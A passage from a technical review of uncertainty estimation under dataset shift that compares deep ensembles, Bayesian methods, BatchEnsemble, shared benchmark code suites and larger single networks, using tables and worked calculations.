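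Seligmann and colleagues looked for the source of this advantage. Weaker weight decay made the single network more accurate on comments, but it still trailed MFVI. Restricting SWAG and MC dropout to the last layer did not improve their results on reviews. The team did not test whether numerical precision played a role, though they trained most variational models at full precision and used faster mixed precision for the other methods where they could.

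The worst-group score for comments is hard to interpret because every comment in a group has the same true label. Koh and colleagues divide the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic groups. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, as seems likely, a network can raise its score by classifying more comments as toxic. MC dropout lost nine points on the worst group while its overall accuracy rose slightly, which suggests that it simply classified fewer comments as toxic. The single network's ECE was 0.353 on this group and 0.012 on all comments together. The group's ECE is equally hard to interpret because, as in the retinal test that contained only diseased eyes, all the examples have the same label.

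Methods that use the group labels during training can score much higher on this measure. One such method, Group DRO, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. It reached 70.0% in the experiments by Koh and colleagues.

### Did the text ensembles end in one region of weights?

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because all members started from the same pretrained weights and stayed in one region of weight space. The members did make nearly identical predictions. An ensemble's NLL equals its members' mean NLL only if they all give the true label the same probability, and on the comments the two differ by just 0.003. But this doesn't establish that the members' weights were close, because networks in different regions can also make the same predictions.

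The shared starting point cannot be the whole explanation. On the animal, land-use and cell images, the ensemble members also started from one pretrained network and initially differed only in their new final layer, yet ensembling helped a great deal. It also helped some text models, lowering MFVI's NLL by 0.150 on reviews, ten times as much as for ordinary networks, and by 0.068 on all comments.

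To rule out short training as the cause, Seligmann and colleagues point out that training made a similar number of weight updates on both tasks, 97,000 for the animal photographs and 84,000 for the comments. But the size of the updates also matters. Both tasks used Adam, an optimiser that usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The learning rate was 0.00003 for the animals and 0.00001 for the comments, so a weight could move at most about 2.9 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. The text networks may have stayed closer together simply because their weights moved less.

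Other work makes the general idea plausible. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that ensembles fine-tuned from one language model tend to perform only marginally better than a single model. The members differ in the random initial weights of the final layer, the order of the data and the units that dropout switches off, but fine-tuning usually leaves their weights close to the pretrained ones. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), networks that split off later from a shared, partly trained model differed less from each other, and the differences shrank according to a power law.

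In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained small BERT models from scratch, without pretraining, to classify the sentiment of sentences. Larger ensembles of these models gave clearly better likelihoods, so BERT's design itself is unlikely to prevent ensembles from working. This is not a controlled test of pretraining, because the data and network sizes also differed from those in the WILDS experiments.

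A direct test would measure the loss at $(1-t)\theta_1+t\theta_2$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of two fine-tuned members. If the loss stays low throughout, the two networks lie in one basin, while a rise in loss between them would count against the explanation. Another test would compare five copies of one pretrained model with five different pretrained models of similar accuracy. *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) describes a set-up with both kinds of ensemble. Repeating the fine-tuning at several learning rates would show whether distance from the starting point matters. Since both text tasks used DistilBERT, any of these tests should also include another language model.

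### Comparisons from 2025

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members on eight tasks, including the WILDS animal photographs and tissue slides. Their ensembles were more varied than those of Seligmann and colleagues because the members differed in architecture or pretrained starting point. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test Bayesian methods or text, so their results have no bearing on MFVI's lead or the failure of the DistilBERT ensembles.

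Jordahn and colleagues examined whether ensembling Bayesian networks is worthwhile, though not on WILDS. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and design and built ensembles of up to 20. They ranked five methods by likelihood on ordinary test data, where 1 is the best possible average rank. Without ensembling, SWAG averaged 1.4 and the plain network 4.6. With 20 members, the plain deep ensemble came first at 2.2, ahead of SWAG at 3.1 and last-layer Laplace at 3.4.

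The Bayesian ensembles remained slightly better than plain ones on unfamiliar data, but often did worse on ordinary data. This fits the small advantages some Bayesian ensembles had on the WILDS images. Those ensembles had at most five members, so the WILDS results cannot show whether the advantages would persist in larger ensembles.

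## Uncertainty Baselines and later shared code suites

The comparisons so far each used their own code, which probably explains some of their disagreements. For example, the two retinal benchmarks ranked MFVI very differently, and ordinary networks got quite different scores in the two studies of the WILDS comments. Shared code suites are meant to prevent such differences by giving everyone the same datasets, networks, scores and tuned baselines.

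### Why published baselines are hard to compare

Nado, Band and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Baselines*, describe three obstacles to comparing methods: tuning every method well takes more computing power than many groups have, papers leave out relevant competing methods, and poor documentation makes experiments hard to repeat. Researchers who later re-examine a group of papers often find that a simpler baseline works best and that the original experiments tuned it too little.

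Uneven tuning can produce a ranking even when the methods are equally good. Suppose two methods' scores across possible settings follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of 50 settings is on average $2.25\sigma$ above the mean, while the best of five is $1.16\sigma$ above it. A researcher who tries 50 settings for a new method and five for an old one will, on average, report an advantage of about one standard deviation for the new method.

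Ashukha and colleagues point out that no single metric measures every desirable property of an uncertainty estimate. Papers therefore report many different metrics, which also makes their results harder to compare. A suite can compute all of these metrics for every method.

### Uncertainty Baselines

Nado and colleagues released a suite that covers 19 methods and nine tasks, with at least five metrics per task. Nado and Tran (2021) present it in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* as the successor to three earlier collections, including the code for the 2019 Google study and the first retinal benchmark.

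Each baseline is a self-contained script that trains and evaluates one method on one dataset. A researcher with a new idea can copy the most similar script and change a few lines without learning a new framework. The team also planned to keep leaderboards in the code repository and to release trained networks so that others could calculate a new score without retraining.

The suite had 83 baselines out of a possible 171 combinations of 19 methods and nine tasks, so it did not cover every method on every task. Its lists for CIFAR and ImageNet include MC dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles, but not SWAG or the Laplace approximation.

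Shared code also did not guarantee that all methods were tuned equally. For the retinal task, the Uncertainty Baselines team ran two rounds of 50 trials and chose the settings with the highest validation AUC in the second round. For CIFAR, ImageNet and two text tasks, the team referred readers to the papers that introduced each method, so differences in tuning effort between those papers may have carried over into the baselines. In October 2021, Nado and Tran wrote that they had fully released the tuning results and final networks only for the retinal baselines.

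The paper does not say which method performed best. Its main chart shows accuracy and ECE for eight baselines on four test sets:

- ordinary ImageNet
- the corrupted images of ImageNet-C
- ImageNet-A, photographs selected because networks misclassify them
- ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set

Nado and colleagues left out the chart's legend to discourage readers from comparing specific methods, and directed them to the leaderboards instead. Readers therefore cannot tell from the chart which method leads on either score, or whether the leading method is worth the computation it requires.

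Because the results are in the repository, their value depends partly on whether anyone maintains it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a code change on April 29, 2025, and 122 open issues. OpenTrain AI, an automated directory of research code, lists a later change on February 2, 2026. If the directory is right, the repository was still active in early 2026. But neither listing describes the changes, which could be anything from a small repair to a new baseline, so the dates do not show that anyone was still checking the baselines or updating the leaderboards.

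### Shifts and the error-retention score

The Shifts benchmark, which Andrey Malinin and colleagues released in 2021, supplies large datasets with natural shifts. Its three tasks are forecasting temperature, translating English into Russian, and predicting vehicle motion. The shifted test data come from climates, kinds of text, and cities or driving conditions absent from the training data.

The benchmark's error-retention score resembles the referral curves for retinal screening, but it replaces the least certain predictions with the truth instead of removing them. Sort the $N$ predictions from most to least certain and call their errors $e_1,\dots,e_N$. If the user keeps the first $k$ predictions, the mean error is

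$$R(k/N)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i,$$

and the score is the area under this curve. Lower is better.

Suppose four forecasts, from most to least certain, have squared errors of 2, 4, 1 and 9. The curve rises through 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.75 and 4, and its area is 1.44. Sorting the same forecasts at random would give an average area of 2, and sorting them perfectly would give 1.19. A second model with squared errors half as large but useless uncertainty estimates would have an average area of 1, which is better than the first model's best possible score. Because the score combines accuracy with the quality of uncertainty estimates, the top-ranked model may be accurate but have poor uncertainty estimates.

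Ensembles are baselines in all three tasks. The weather baselines include ensembles of decision trees, so those results are not only about neural networks.

### Torch-Uncertainty

In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) criticise Uncertainty Baselines for having fewer methods and not integrating them. Their own PyTorch library runs every method through a common routine for each type of task. It includes deep ensembles, several lighter ensembles, MC dropout, variational inference, Laplace, SWAG and temperature scaling, and calculates 26 metrics. Users can easily combine methods, for example by building an ensemble of Laplace models.

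The routine can also save a separate copy of the network at its best point on each validation metric. A network may reach its lowest ECE and its highest accuracy at different stages of training, so a comparison that saves only the most accurate copy favours methods for which the two coincide.

The library includes corrupted versions of MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, but the benchmark tables in the paper do not use them, so the tables do not show how much calibration worsens as corruption grows. The image classification benchmark tests models on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on images from unfamiliar classes, which are either similar to the training classes ("near") or clearly different from them ("far"). All the models are Vision Transformers (ViT-B/16).

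| | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | AUROC, far (%) | AUROC, near (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 90.75 | 77.96 |
| Single network, scaled | 80.67 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 90.44 | 77.72 |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 82.19 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 92.05 | 78.76 |
| Deep ensemble of 3, scaled | 82.19 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 91.18 | 77.99 |
| Packed ensemble | 79.23 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 89.84 | 76.38 |
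| MIMO | 80.59 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 89.13 | 78.05 |

"Scaled" means with temperature scaling. A packed ensemble fits several smaller networks into one, and MIMO trains one network to classify several images at once. The paper's ECE column has a percentage label, but an error of 0.01% would be implausibly small, so the figures are almost certainly fractions.

The deep ensemble is the most accurate and the best at detecting unfamiliar images. Its ECE is higher than the single network's, probably because averaging made it underconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this but removes nearly all of the ensemble's advantage on the near classes.

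With the 1,000 classes here, temperature scaling can change AUROC because it can change the order of images by confidence, which it cannot do with only two classes. Suppose one image's top output is 2 above the next and far above the rest, while another image's top output is 8.5 above all 999 others. The network's confidence is 88% for the first image and 83% for the second. At a temperature of 0.8, it is 92% for the first and 98% for the second, so their order reverses.

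Torch-Uncertainty's benchmark conflicts with an earlier result on averaging predictions over altered copies of an image. Ashukha and colleagues found that averaging over randomly cropped and flipped copies came close to a deep ensemble on ImageNet, but in the benchmark, averaging over altered copies cut accuracy from 80.67% to 75.12%. Lafage and colleagues do not explain the drop. The random crops used in training can keep as little as 8% of an image, so if the test copies were cropped the same way, many of them would have missed the object.

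A smaller benchmark tests BERT, a pretrained language model, on the sentiment of film reviews. The ensemble has three classifiers on a shared pretrained model. It classified 93.0% of the sentences correctly, against 92.55% for one classifier, a difference of only four sentences out of 872. It was better at separating film reviews from other text, with an AUROC of 74.8% against 70.2%. Some of that other text is reviews of other things, whose sentiment the network can still classify correctly. This is covariate shift, and it would be more useful to know whether the network's predictions on these reviews were accurate and calibrated than whether it could tell them apart from film reviews.

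Results from a shared pipeline can still contain errors. For the time-series dataset Adiac, the paper lists 100% accuracy with MC dropout and 76% for the same design without it, which is almost certainly a mistake.

### How BatchEnsemble shares one weight matrix

BatchEnsemble is a method whose merits a suite ought to be able to settle. Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba proposed it in 2020 as a way to get the benefits of an ensemble with little more memory than one network. All members share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $i$ has two vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

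$$W_i=W\circ r_is_i^{\top},\qquad W_ix=\big(W(s_i\circ x)\big)\circ r_i$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The matrix $r_is_i^\top$ has rank one, since each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector. For example, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad r_i=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad s_i=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so}\quad W_i=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-3&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

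Using the second formula, the computer can rescale the layer's inputs by $s_i$, apply the shared matrix and rescale the outputs by $r_i$, without building $W_i$. It can do this for all members in one batch.

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 266,240. Having fewer weights restricts how members can differ. Each rescaling affects a whole row or column, so in the two-by-two example, no member can differ from another in just one weight if all the weights are nonzero.

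Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the combinations of members BatchEnsemble can represent have measure zero among those a deep ensemble can represent. This proof alone does not show that the members must behave alike, because a set of measure zero can still cross several loss basins, as a line in a plane can.

### BatchEnsemble on corrupted images

Wen and colleagues reported that BatchEnsemble was competitive with deep ensembles on shifted images. Uncertainty Baselines included the method for CIFAR and ImageNet in 2021, but the unlabelled chart in the Uncertainty Baselines paper does not show how it compared.

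In January 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues tested it again, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, four members and five random seeds. The table gives their results on clean images and at the highest corruption severity. Disagreement is the mutual information introduced earlier.

| | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
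| Single network | 0.941 | 0.034 | 0.558 | 0.323 | 2.545 | none |
| MC dropout | 0.936 | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 2.054 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 0.007 | 0.575 | 0.206 | 1.682 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.938 | 0.032 | 0.547 | 0.308 | 2.357 | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble's results are very close to the single network's, and on corrupted images their confidence intervals overlap for all three scores. Its members disagree with each other less than a twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's do. Zamyatin and colleagues write that deep ensembles were the most accurate throughout, but MC dropout was more accurate on corrupted images, by less than the margin of error.

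BatchEnsemble saved memory, using 11.22 million weights compared with 44.71 million for the deep ensemble. It saved little training time, taking 61 minutes compared with 75, because the team passed every image through all four members. The original version divides each batch among the members, which takes less computation but gives each member a quarter of the examples at each step.

The team also trained a small fully connected network on MNIST. The BatchEnsemble members again made nearly identical predictions, even on corrupted digits and on pictures of clothes. Their weights pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1, compared with 0 for unrelated weights.

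Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results largely to scale, since Wen and colleagues trained wider and deeper networks, such as a ResNet-32×4, for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Longer training is the more plausible part of this explanation, because a ResNet-32×4 has about seven million weights, fewer than the ResNet-18.

### BatchEnsemble on tables and time series

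Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues reported the opposite result, also in January 2026, in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. They tested BatchEnsemble on five tabular datasets and two time series and concluded that it matches deep ensembles and clearly beats MC dropout.

To create a shift in the tabular data, they picked the two most influential numerical features and moved the examples with extreme values, in the top or bottom 2.5% of either feature, from the training data to the test set. This is true covariate shift because they selected examples by their inputs alone. The shift is diluted because, by their formula, only about half of the test examples have extreme values.

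The clearest effect was on California house prices, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The squared errors below are the squares of the paper's approximate root-mean-square errors, 0.18 and 0.54. A network with well-scaled uncertainty would have an average predicted variance close to its squared error.

| California, shifted | Squared error | Predicted variance | Part due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
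| Single network | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0 |
| MC dropout | 0.29 | 0.226 | 0.176 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.03 | 0.417 | 0.386 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.03 | 0.111 | 0.073 |

BatchEnsemble predicted prices as well as the deep ensemble did, and much better than the other two methods. Its members disagreed only a fifth as much as the deep ensemble's, but this was arguably an advantage, because the deep ensemble's average variance was about 13 times its squared error. The deep ensemble still had a slightly better NLL.

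On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, BatchEnsemble had the best scores of the four methods under shift. Its disagreement was 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the deep ensemble and 0.022 for MC dropout, so disagreement probably doesn't explain its lead. Sharing weights may have reduced overfitting. The team used the same settings for every method and trained for 500 passes without weight decay, so better tuning might have helped the single network and the deep ensemble.

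Several of the other results are ties, which are only weak evidence that the methods are equally good. Blørstad and colleagues call two methods tied when the ranges within one standard error of their five-run averages overlap. Two of the tabular datasets have fewer than 600 examples, so their test sets have only about 90 and 110.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

| | Zamyatin and colleagues | Blørstad and colleagues |
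|---|---|---|
| Data | images | tables and time series |
| Network | ResNet-18; a small network for MNIST | two hidden layers of 32 units; a recurrent network for time series |
| Members | 4 | 10 |
| Starting values of the member vectors | Gaussian, mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 | random signs |
| Weight decay | yes | no |

Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are the problem, because they reuse the same weights across an image, and this reuse may make it hard for ensemble members to differ. They acknowledge that this does not explain the MNIST result, where the network had no convolutions.

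Zamyatin and colleagues let the ensemble members differ more within each convolutional filter. On corrupted images, disagreement between members rose from 0.008 to 0.039 and ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.275, but accuracy also fell, from 0.547 to 0.521.

Network size could matter more than the type of data. In the tabular networks, between 40% and 64% of BatchEnsemble's weights belong to individual members, because the shared matrices are tiny and there are ten members. The figure is about 0.4% in the ResNet-18 and about 7% in the MNIST network. Members with so few weights of their own may be less able to differ from one another.

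Torch-Uncertainty's benchmarks are evidence against both explanations. Lafage and colleagues tested a network with 50 hidden units and ensembles of five on two tabular regression datasets, Boston housing and Concrete. On Boston, BatchEnsemble's NLL was 0.038, against −0.134 for a single network and −0.139 for a deep ensemble. On Concrete, the NLLs were 0.200, 0.134 and 0.093, in the same order. BatchEnsemble was worse than a single network on both small datasets, without any shift. It also did badly at labelling each pixel in synthetic driving scenes, where the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 64.9%, compared with 71.6% for a single network and 74.9% for a deep ensemble.

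These results are not fully independent of the CIFAR-10 results, because Zamyatin and colleagues took most of their default settings from Torch-Uncertainty. A weakness in those defaults could have affected both.

The starting values of the member vectors are a good candidate. With random signs, each entry of $r_is_i^\top$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the weights of two members have an expected cosine similarity of zero when training starts. With the Gaussian values, the entries have a mean of 1 and a mean square of $(1+0.5^2)^2$, which gives a similarity of about

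$$\frac{1}{(1+0.5^2)^2}=0.64.$$

The members that ended up nearly identical on MNIST had therefore started out fairly similar. Blørstad and colleagues did not test Gaussian starting values, and Zamyatin and colleagues did not test random signs, although each group describes its own choice as the original one.

Training with both kinds of starting values in the same pipeline would test this explanation. With five seeds for each kind, the ResNet-18 experiment would need ten training runs, each taking about an hour on one graphics card.

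## Single larger networks against ensembles

Most of the comparisons so far compared an ensemble with single networks the size of one member, so the ensemble had several times as many weights. The doubled-filter control in the 2019 Google study addressed this for only one small network. Networks that are more accurate on ordinary images also tend to be more accurate on shifted ones. An ensemble may therefore do better under shift only because it is a more accurate classifier, in which case one larger network could do as well.

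Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this objection in detail. They accept that ensembles do better under shift than their individual members, but dispute the usual explanation that differences between members protect an ensemble in a way no single network can match. *Shifts* (2021), which introduced the benchmark of that name, gives one version of this explanation, in which each network relies on different misleading clues in the training data and averaging partly cancels their effects.

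### An ensemble and a wide network with the same score

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, trained on CIFAR-10, with one WideResNet-18-4, a network with wider layers. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by the same procedure. The researchers matched the two on score, not on parameters or computation, so the experiment does not show which is more efficient.

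Two classifiers can have the same average score and still do well on different images. The team therefore measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each image. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some of this correlation is automatic, because an image that the ResNet-18 got badly wrong leaves both models a lot of room to improve. But the improvements were about as similar as those of two ensembles, or two single networks, with matching scores. The ensemble thus seems to fix much the same mistakes as a larger network.

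### Shifted scores plotted against ordinary ones

A broader test used 137 networks of 32 designs for CIFAR-10, and 78 networks for ImageNet. Abe and colleagues plotted each network's score on shifted data against its score on ordinary data. Other researchers had found that accuracies plotted this way lie close to a line. If $g$ is the line fitted to single networks, a model's effective robustness is

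$$s_{\text{shifted}}-g(s_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

which is the part of its shifted score that its ordinary score does not predict.

Suppose single networks with 90% accuracy on ordinary images reach 75% on shifted ones, and those with 95% reach 85%. On a line through these two points, 93% ordinary accuracy corresponds to 81% shifted accuracy. An ensemble that raises ordinary accuracy from 90% to 93% and shifted accuracy from 75% to 81% gains twice as much under shift, but its effective robustness is zero because it falls on the line. So the ensembles' wider lead under shift in many of the earlier tables is not evidence that they are more robust than single networks with the same ordinary accuracy.

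The real ensembles, each with four members, lay on the same line as the single networks. Lines fitted separately to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. The relation was less linear for NLL, but Abe and colleagues again found no difference between ensembles and single networks, and they found none for the Brier score. Mixing different architectures in one ensemble did not help either, which counts against the idea that more varied members cancel more of each other's errors.

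Calibration was harder to test because a single network's ECE on ordinary data hardly predicts its ECE under shift, which leaves no trend to compare ensembles against. Abe and colleagues therefore used a related measure, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. By that measure, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar calibration on ordinary data. But many of the claims for ensembles rest on ECE, and this method cannot test those directly.

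### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar inputs

Members of an ensemble disagree more on shifted images, and researchers often treat this as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. To examine it, Abe and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble with average prediction $\bar p$,

$$U(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m}U(p_m)+\frac1M\sum_{m}\|p_m-\bar p\|^2 .$$

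As in the earlier split of entropy, the first term is the average uncertainty of the individual members and the second is their disagreement. The three networks in that example gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to class A, so the first term is 0.18 and the second is 0.284.

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between ensemble members helps detect shifted images beyond what the members' own uncertainty shows. They used ten ensembles for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, each with five members. At any given level of member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same on ordinary and shifted images, with differences that were either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

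Disagreement can still rise overall. Suppose, in an invented example, that members disagree by 0.02 on images they find easy and by 0.20 on images they find hard. If 20% of ordinary images are hard, average disagreement is 0.056. If shift makes half the images hard, the average rises to 0.11, even though disagreement within each group is unchanged. A single network's own uncertainty would also have shown that more images were hard.

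Abe and colleagues contrast this with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model simple enough to calculate exactly. Its posterior variance was higher away from the training data even after they controlled for label noise. They conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a posterior. However, the comparison is not quite fair to ensembles. The noise in the Gaussian process example is unrelated to unfamiliarity, but a network's own uncertainty often rises on unfamiliar images, so controlling for it removes part of the evidence that an image is unfamiliar. All the shifted images also came from classes in the training data, so the result does not show whether disagreement helps to detect new classes.

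### What the argument leaves standing

The argument runs as follows:

1. Ensembles beat their members on shifted data.
2. Among single networks, a better score on ordinary data predicts a better score on shifted data.
3. Ensembles follow the same relation as single networks.
4. Disagreement between members adds little to what their own uncertainty already indicates.
5. A single network with the ensemble's ordinary score should therefore do about as well under shift.

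The conclusion helps only users who can train the larger network. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always easy, and they still recommend ensembling as a simple and reliable way to improve a network. Someone with a working design can train it four more times in parallel, without retuning. At a fixed network size, an ensemble's gains over a single member are undisputed.

The main plots also use fairly mild shifts, from CIFAR-10 to other photographs of the same ten classes and from ImageNet to a re-collected test set. Results on corrupted images are in an appendix. In the Google study, the ensemble's clearest lead in calibration on CIFAR-10 came under strong corruption, so strong corruption would test the objection harder than these mild shifts do.

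### Architecture and calibration on ImageNet-C

The objection is more plausible if larger or newer single networks keep their calibration under strong corruption. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* with 180 models from 16 families, none of them ensembles. They fitted temperatures on 10,000 uncorrupted images from the ImageNet validation set, then tested on the other 40,000 and on the corrupted versions of those 40,000 in all 75 ImageNet-C sets.

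In Minderer and colleagues' plots of the ImageNet-C results, ECE generally rose with severity, as in the Google study. Both before and after temperature scaling, it rose more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which are not based on convolutions, than for the other families. For the three best families, ECE changed much less than classification error.

Size had opposite effects on calibration for ordinary and corrupted images. On ordinary ImageNet, a larger Vision Transformer had a lower error rate than a smaller one (11.8% against 19.4%) but a higher ECE (0.017 against 0.010). Under strong corruption, larger models in most families were better calibrated than smaller ones. This supports the objection, because a user can improve calibration under shift by enlarging a single network.

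Minderer and colleagues attribute much of the difference in calibration between model families to architecture. To check whether pretraining could explain it, they compared versions of one convolutional network, BiT, pretrained on three datasets ranging from 1.3 million to 300 million images. After temperature scaling, a small version had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The check used images without dataset shift, so it supports the role of architecture under shift only indirectly.

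They also asked whether differences in ECE matter in practice, using a setting like retinal referral, where a user can decline to act on uncertain predictions. One BiT network had an error rate eight percentage points lower than another, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. The more accurate network was the better choice as long as the user declined no more than about 70% of predictions. A small advantage in calibration is therefore a poor reason to choose a less accurate model, whether a single network or an ensemble.

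### Plex and large pretrained models

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared larger single networks with ensembles of smaller ones, all pretrained on large datasets. Their Vision Transformers had about 22 million, 87 million and 325 million parameters. Each step up in size took about four times as much computation, the same increase as going from one smaller network to an ensemble of four. The larger network tended to beat the ensemble on both ImageNet accuracy and a combined score for uncertainty, robustness and adaptation.

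The team therefore looked for methods that add little computation. Plex uses BatchEnsemble in some of the later layers and changes the final layer. For images, the new final layer estimates how noisy the label is for each input. For text, it is a Gaussian process layer, which gives less certain predictions far from the training data. The full combinations ranked best on average across 139 measures for images and 54 for text. BatchEnsemble worked better when the team used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning, while the final-layer methods needed only fine-tuning.

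On ordinary images, Plex roughly halved the average ECE, which was already below 0.025. On six other image datasets, it lowered ECE by roughly 3%, presumably percentage points. Two of those six datasets contain ordinary test images with new labels that record disagreement between human raters, so this average does not measure shift alone.

Network size often mattered more than the added methods. When networks trained on CIFAR-100 had to recognise CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, the smallest Plex model had an AUROC of 0.864 and the largest had 0.954. A plain network of the largest size reached 0.929, and a deep ensemble of such networks reached 0.946.

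The members of that ensemble were pretrained separately. An ensemble whose members all started from one pretrained network reached 0.940. Across the five such tests, separate pretraining gave a higher AUROC in four and the same in one. The differences are small, but they fit the suspicion from the WILDS text results that a shared starting point limits how much members can differ.

Tran and colleagues also used the retinal benchmark with photographs from India. The table gives their results for the largest Vision Transformer, pretrained on either ImageNet-21K (a larger version of ImageNet) or JFT (Google's private collection of web images).

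| | Accuracy, EyePACS (%) | Accuracy, APTOS (%) | NLL, APTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 ensemble, not pretrained | 91.6 | 87.6 | 0.92 |
| Plain, ImageNet-21K | 89.8 | 87.2 | 0.59 |
| Plex, ImageNet-21K | 89.8 | 88.4 | 0.44 |
| Plain, JFT | 88.7 | 85.5 | 0.49 |
| Plex, JFT | 90.0 | 88.8 | 0.45 |

With ImageNet-21K, the plain network and Plex were equally accurate on the familiar photographs, but Plex was more accurate on the Indian ones. This looks like the effective robustness that Abe and colleagues did not find in ensembles. However, the result comes from a single dataset, and the table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs.

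The published table also makes Plex look better than it is. Its ResNet-50 figures match those of the dropout ensemble in the benchmark by Band and colleagues, but the FSVI ensemble in that benchmark was slightly more accurate than Plex on APTOS. Plex was worse than the older deep ensemble at choosing which patients to refer, with an area under the accuracy curve of 90.4% against 91.0%. The new final layer alone reached 91.2%, so BatchEnsemble added nothing useful on this test.

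### Replies in defence of ensembles

Some of the Plex results favour uncertainty methods over size. On text, a Plex model with 250 million parameters was better calibrated on average than a plain model with 880 million. Among the image models, loss on the pretraining data predicted most later scores well, but not calibration error. Larger networks may therefore match the accuracy gains of ensembles more easily than the calibration gains.

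An ensemble can also use less computation by not running every member on every image. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, run one member first and run the others only if its uncertainty is close to the threshold for accepting a prediction. If two networks require equal computation and 20% of images need the second, the average computation per image is 1.2 times that of a single network, instead of two times.

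Xia and Bouganis measured the share of ImageNet images a model could classify while keeping its error rate on them at 5%. A cascade of small EfficientNet-B2 networks matched a single, larger EfficientNet-B4 with less than 30% of the arithmetic operations. They also found that ensembles improved results on out-of-distribution data more reliably than larger networks did, contrary to what Abe and colleagues would predict. However, cascades don't reduce training computation or storage, and they could save less computation at prediction time if shift makes more images borderline.

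Experiments on language models provide the strongest evidence that size cannot always replace an ensemble, although they did not test dataset shift. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fixed the amount of training text but did not limit computation. It estimated that the loss of a single model would level off at 3.43 as its size grew, while the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would level off at 3.34 as members were added. An ensemble of only three had a lower loss than the single-model limit. Choosing the members' training settings to suit a large ensemble lowered the ensemble's limit further, to 3.27.

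*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compared ensembles with larger single models trained with the same amount of compute, and most of the ensembles had higher loss. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew. The fitted laws predict that ensembles will eventually achieve lower loss than single models, provided the laws still hold at that scale.

### Pretrained vision models in 2025 and 2026

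The objection remains unsettled for current vision models. Recent studies confirm that ensembling helps and that single networks have changed considerably since 2019, but most do not compare ensembles with single networks at equal compute. Roschewitz and colleagues, for example, ensembled fine-tuned versions of models such as DINOv2 and CLIP and compared the ensembles with their own members. Abe and colleagues never disputed that ensembles improve on their members.

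In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) and three older ones. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. As the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe, ECE rose for the older networks but fell for the newer ones.

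An underconfident network's ECE can fall under corruption because its accuracy drops toward its confidence, so the fall does not mean that the newer networks respond better to shift. If all of ConvNeXt's calibration error is underconfidence, its average confidence on ordinary images is 76.8%, which is 9.4 points below its accuracy. If corruption then lowered accuracy by 15 points and confidence by only eight, the gap would shrink to 2.4 points. Minderer and colleagues described this effect earlier in an EfficientNet trained with label smoothing, which makes a network less confident. Once they corrected its confidence on ordinary images, its ECE rose with corruption like that of other networks.

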